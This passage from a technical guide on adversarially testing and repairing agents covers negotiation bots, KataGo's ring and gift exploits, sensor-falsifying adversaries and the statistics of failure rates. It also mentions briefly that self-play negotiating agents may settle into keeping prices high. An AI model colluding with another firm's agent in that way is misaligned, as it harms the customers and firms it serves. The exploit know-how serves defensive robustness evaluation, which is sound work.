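None of these checks replaces a test with people if the developer intends to make claims about people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. The tester should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. In the 2017 negotiation experiment, the model that ranked first against the imitator ranked third with people.

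### When the counterpart is another firm's agent

If the tested agent will deal with a supplier's software, its opponent should resemble that software, not a person. Long, polite messages in complete sentences are normal for a language model, though they would suggest that a simulated person is unrealistic. The reference policy in this case should be a mixture of the agents in the market, built from logs of past dealings or from several current models with different instructions.

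The choice of counterpart model can matter a great deal, although there seems to be little published evidence from dealings between firms' agents. The nearest evidence is from *Lost in Simulation*, where changing only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Testing with only one counterpart model may therefore give a result several percentage points higher or lower than other models would give.

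Self-play copies can be realistic opponents in this setting. If the other firm has built its agent on the same base model, the two agents may share habits and interpret odd phrases in the same way. Conventions that would be useless with people, including the habit of keeping prices high, could then appear in real dealings. The tester should therefore include some copies alongside models from other developers.

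A trained exploiter can be realistic as well. A firm that negotiates with the tested agent thousands of times can train its own agent on the results, much as the tester does. Its typical behaviour may then move closer to the worst permitted behaviour as its agent learns what works. Software can also repeat an exploit exactly in every negotiation, so the tested agent is much less protected by an exploit's strange wording than it would be against people. The more often a counterpart can try and the more it stands to gain, the lower the $\lambda$ a tester should use to represent it.

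## Repairing the agent, testing again and deciding on release

Once a valid opponent has beaten the agent, the developer will want to fix the weakness before release. The work has five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure in fresh episodes, using the settings the agent will have in use.
2. Find the cause by removing the suspected trigger and checking that the failure disappears.
3. Repair the agent by retraining it, changing its instructions or adding a rule in ordinary code.
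4. Rerun all the stored opponents, along with some ordinary counterparts.
5. Freeze the repaired agent and train new opponents against it.

Settings matter in the first step because a single setting can determine whether an exploit works. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go opponent that begins by passing several times. When this opponent plays black, KataGo could win immediately by passing too, but one of KataGo's settings prevents that. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the opponent plays black, although a new opponent would probably have found another attack.

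The fourth step shows whether the repair stopped the known attacks and whether it made the agent worse in other ways. For example, Czempin and Gleave point out that after Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated runner against a blocker, the runner did worse against its ordinary opponent.

Only the fifth step tests the repair. The stored opponents learned to beat the old agent, and the repaired agent may only have learned to recognise them. For example, the seller that walks away at the mention of a cheaper rival might learn to keep talking only when it reads the words "cheaper rival". It would then pass against the stored buyer but might still walk away from someone who says "I've had another quote". A new buyer trained by regret would be rewarded for finding that phrase. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences against attacks on language models look stronger than they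 are when researchers test them only with fixed attacks or attacks that use little computation.

### Three repairs to Go programs

KataGo has gone through repair and retesting several times. The first patch, which banned early passing, stopped one attack but led to another. Tseng and colleagues then studied three defences against the cyclic-adversary, an opponent that captures a ring of KataGo's stones.

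As the first defence, KataGo's developer has since December 2022 started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions that contain such rings. By December 2023 the program no longer lost to the original cyclic-adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained two new opponents that beat it. One, which had already trained against an earlier repaired version, found another ring attack. The other started from an early copy of the cyclic-adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a plan that relies on taking one back, although the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture.

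The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the new ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0% over 200 games. The repair would have seemed successful if testing had stopped at the fourth step. But Tseng and colleagues used another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of KataGo's training compute, to adapt an older opponent, which won 75% of its games by using a larger ring.

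The second defence ran the whole cycle for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, and then a new opponent trained against the updated program. With a moderate amount of search, the final program beat nearly all its earlier opponents almost every time, but the ninth opponent still beat it in 59% of games. Attacking took 5,114 GPU-days of computation, compared with 282 for defending.

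The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Such a network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so KataGo might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. An adapted ring attack still beat it in 78% of games, so convolution was not the cause. The researchers now suspect self-play training, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

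The table gives the results for each defence. The last column includes the training of any earlier opponent from which the new one started.

| Repaired program | New opponent | Program's visits per move | Opponent's wins | New training, GPU-days | Opponent's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
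| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 1,697 | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 293 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth opponent | 4,096 | 59% | 1,005 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 1,005 | 26% |
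| Nine rounds | Separate run from an early copy | 512 | 81% | 1,237 | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separate run from the finished cyclic-adversary | 512 | 91% | 211 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 409 | 467% |

The 467% is high because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training. All the opponents examined 600 positions per move, slightly more than the program did in the rows with 512 visits. This advantage does not explain their success, because the three opponents in those rows still won 13% to 29% of games when they did no search.

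The repairs helped. The two separate opponents won only 4% and 5% of games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic-adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired program at that setting. But the nine-round program also became weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the version it started from. Nearly all the successful attacks were still rings, which a human player can easily learn to counter. The programs seem to have learned to defend against particular shapes rather than rings in general.

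A later design shows how testing only against an existing opponent can mislead. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolution with transformer layers. Starting from positions that already contained rings, the cyclic-adversary beat an ordinary network in 70.4% of games and the combined one in 23.9%. This is evidence that the combined network handles those rings better, but nobody trained a new opponent against it. The pure transformer had looked even safer in a comparable check, losing only 2.5% of full games to the old cyclic-adversary at 512 visits.

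### Which opponents to train against

A developer who repairs an agent by retraining it must choose whether it faces only the latest opponent, all past opponents, or one that keeps learning alongside it. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, using a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The front turbine slows the wind reaching the one behind, so a controller can raise total output by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind. The adversary falsifies the controller's sensor readings within set limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction. This adversary is more like a hacker than a bargaining partner, but the training problem is the same for both.

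The controller trained against only the latest adversary came out best. In its worst pairing, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines without steering, while a controller trained with random sensor noise produced 39% less. That is a large difference, but it is weak evidence for training against only the latest adversary, for several reasons:

- The comparison used the best controller from each method, chosen by its highest average score, and only five wind conditions.
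- Quick and colleagues warn that other random starting points would almost certainly give different results.
- Each controller faced one selected adversary per method, with no new adversary trained for the final comparison. During training, each new adversary had consistently beaten the controller it trained against, so 7.9% is probably not the true worst case.

Training against only the latest adversary also caused forgetting. The sixth-round controller no longer worked well with ordinary noise, and the ninth-round controller did badly even with accurate sensors. Training against all past adversaries gave the best results with both ordinary noise and accurate sensors in nearly every round, although that controller also lost its ability to use accurate sensors after the eighth. The co-trained adversary seemed to overwhelm its controller. A sensible repair therefore mixes the latest opponent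 with stored ones and a good share of ordinary counterparts. Even if the defender is co-trained, as in Self-RedTeam, the finished agent still needs to be attacked afresh.

A hard limit can be more dependable than retraining. The study included a conventional controller that calculates its settings from a model of the farm. Because of its design, false readings could at worst reduce output to the level without steering. The equivalent for a seller is a few lines of code that block any offer below cost, whatever the language model writes. This rule cannot fix weak haggling, but it limits the loss when an opponent finds a new way to exploit the agent.

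### What training against a population achieved

The population experiments by Czempin and Gleave are a cleaner test because they trained new attackers against every finished agent. In Laser Tag, agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to attackers trained for fewer than 15 million on average. Using the largest population almost doubled the training an attacker needed to win, but attackers that continued training for up to 50 million steps still beat the population-trained agents on average.

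Attackers trained against the self-play agents did worse on average after 20 million steps, because their training was unstable and some of those agents were naturally hard to beat. Population training therefore made robustness more consistent and delayed the first successful attack, but did not prevent it.

In the game with two landmarks, the agents' ordinary scores at the end of training differed by less than 3%. An agent trained against a population did about as well under a new attack as a self-play agent did against its usual partner. However, each agent's ordinary score came from games against its own training opponents, so the small difference does not show that it would do equally well against other opponents. The Go and wind-farm results are reasons to measure ordinary performance separately.

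### Reading the numbers

Suppose the repaired seller completes 300 independent negotiations without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.0099.$$

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes when none of them fails. It applies only to the mix of opponents used in the test. KataGo played 200 games against the gift attack without a loss, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% for that opponent, but the next opponent won 75% of its games. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks for a filter written in ordinary code. The same rule would give a bound of 0.02%, but it assumes that the attacks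 are independent, and these evolved from one another.

Episodes can also be related because they share a starting point. Ju and colleagues played 720 games from 24 openings, 30 from each. Their margin of error, about 3 percentage points, is what 720 independent games would give. If some openings are much harder than others, the margin for new openings should be wider. Someone who runs 30 negotiations on each of ten products has the same problem, and can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole products instead of single negotiations.

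Picking the worst result exaggerates it. Suppose 50 opponents each play 20 episodes, and the agent's true failure rate is 10% against every one of them. The chance that a given opponent causes at least five failures, a rate of 25% or more, is 0.043. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

$$1-(1-0.043)^{50}\approx 0.89.$$

So the worst opponent will usually look more than twice as dangerous as it is. Rerunning the selected opponent in fresh episodes, and reporting only those results, corrects this. With 300 fresh episodes, the measured rate would normally fall within about 3.4 percentage points of a true rate of 10%. The same caution applies to the best agent chosen from several repairs, as in the wind-farm study.

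Comparing many pairs of agents creates a similar risk of false alarms. In the freight tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues made 36 comparisons in each market condition and role, and applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Under this correction, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one misses its threshold.

### What a release report should contain

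A release report should let a reader who was not involved in the testing tell how hard the testers tried and what they found. The table lists the report's main contents, with invented examples for the seller.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version | Model, instructions, tools and settings | Release candidate 3, with a price floor in code |
| Access | What opponents could see, query or change | Messages only, with no view of the seller's cost |
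| Search budget | Number of runs, episodes and compute | 12 runs of 50,000 negotiations |
| Failure rate as the budget grows | Results for several saved copies, in fresh episodes | 1% after 5,000 negotiations, 6% after 20,000, 7% after 50,000 |
| Held-out opponents | Results against opponents that played no part in the repair | Four new opponents, the worst causing failures in 7% of 300 talks |
| Validity rate | Share of episodes that met the constraints, and who judged them | 92%, with 200 conversations checked by hand |
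| Severity | Typical and largest loss per failure | Usually 3, at most 25 |
| Untested conditions | What the test left out | More than three rival sellers, and buyers who remember earlier talks |

The failure rate at several search budgets is more useful than a single figure because it shows whether the search was still finding more failures when it stopped. If the rate was still climbing, a larger budget would probably have found a higher one. A flat curve is less informative, because the opponent may be stuck. In the nine-round Go experiment, the opponents from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the programs they trained to beat, but the ninth opponent later beat all three programs, even when they searched heavily. Running the search several times from different starting points gives some protection against mistaking a stuck opponent for a robust agent.

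Budgets for other kinds of search should be just as easy to find. The StressSim abstract, for example, gives the search budget alongside the drop in the agent's success and a drop of at most 10% in how well the customers kept to their goals.

The validity rate should be broken down by difficulty. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* measured how often simulated customers produced valid conversations as their requests grew more complicated. When they had seven pieces of information to convey, the best simulator produced valid conversations 12.6% of the time, and every earlier simulator did so less than 1% of the time. A good overall rate may therefore come mostly from simple tasks.

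Severity needs its own line in the results because failure rates count all failures equally. A flaw that loses the agent 5 in 20% of negotiations has an average loss of 1 per negotiation, while one that loses it 50 in 1% of negotiations averages only 0.5. But if a counterpart can trigger the second flaw at will, the agent loses 50 each time.

Listing untested conditions is important when a defence depends on a particular kind of opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a defence that works with one attacker and one defender in a zero-sum game, but fails when the number of attackers changes and the attackers retrain.

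### Deciding on release

No amount of testing will show that an agent has no weaknesses, so the developer has to decide in advance which ones would stop the release. Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways that can serve as criteria:

- Would a person with ordinary skill have avoided the failure? If so, the agent creates a risk that employing a person would not.
- How much compute does it take to train an opponent that wins reliably? The answer is always an upper bound, since a better method might need less.
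- How quickly does the failure rate fall when the agent has more time to think? The researchers compare this with how quickly the agent improves against a copy of itself whose thinking time stays fixed.

How easily people can copy an exploit may matter more than how hard it is to find. After studying the games, a Go expert on the team used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 program at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The earlier ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he could reproduce the gift attack only when the program barely searched. The larger ring is therefore the more urgent problem for a program that plays the public, since others could learn it from one published game.

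If a weakness remains, the developer can still release the agent with restrictions, such as capping the value of each deal, sending unusual requests to a person, or limiting how often one counterpart can deal with the agent. Czempin and Gleave suggest limiting access so that an attacker cannot gather enough experience to train. Limiting access is more practical for a service with registered customers than for software that anyone can download and run. A severe failure that a counterpart can repeat at will should stop the release unless a restriction reliably contains it.

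### When to test again

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested and the conditions it was tested in. A new base model needs the full test, including newly trained opponents, because it may have both old and new weaknesses. A change to the instructions, the tools or a setting that affects the agent's choices needs a rerun of the stored opponents and at least a short new search, even if the model is the same. It also helps to check that inputs still carry the values the agent learned to use, because the freight agent's mismatch arose between training and deployment.

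An unchanged agent can perform worse when the market changes. The freight program trained without rivals, for example, lost most of its matches once customers became scarce. Reasons to test again include new rules, new kinds of counterpart, prices outside the tested range, and a published exploit against a similar agent.

A falling rank is a less reliable signal. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) followed a bargaining agent called Milton in a pool of more than 450 agents. Milton's rating rose from 2,169 to 2,431, then fell by nearly 400 points within a day. Its play and its share of the payoffs had stayed the same, but the other agents in the pool had changed. Developers should therefore monitor what the agent earns, how often it reaches a deal and how often it breaks its limits.

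Retraining on recent records does not replace a new test either. In the same study, the researchers tried a new bargaining rule for Milton based on games recorded while the other agents were becoming tougher. The rule undervalued turning offers down, so Milton asked for too little and accepted too much, and they withdrew the rule.
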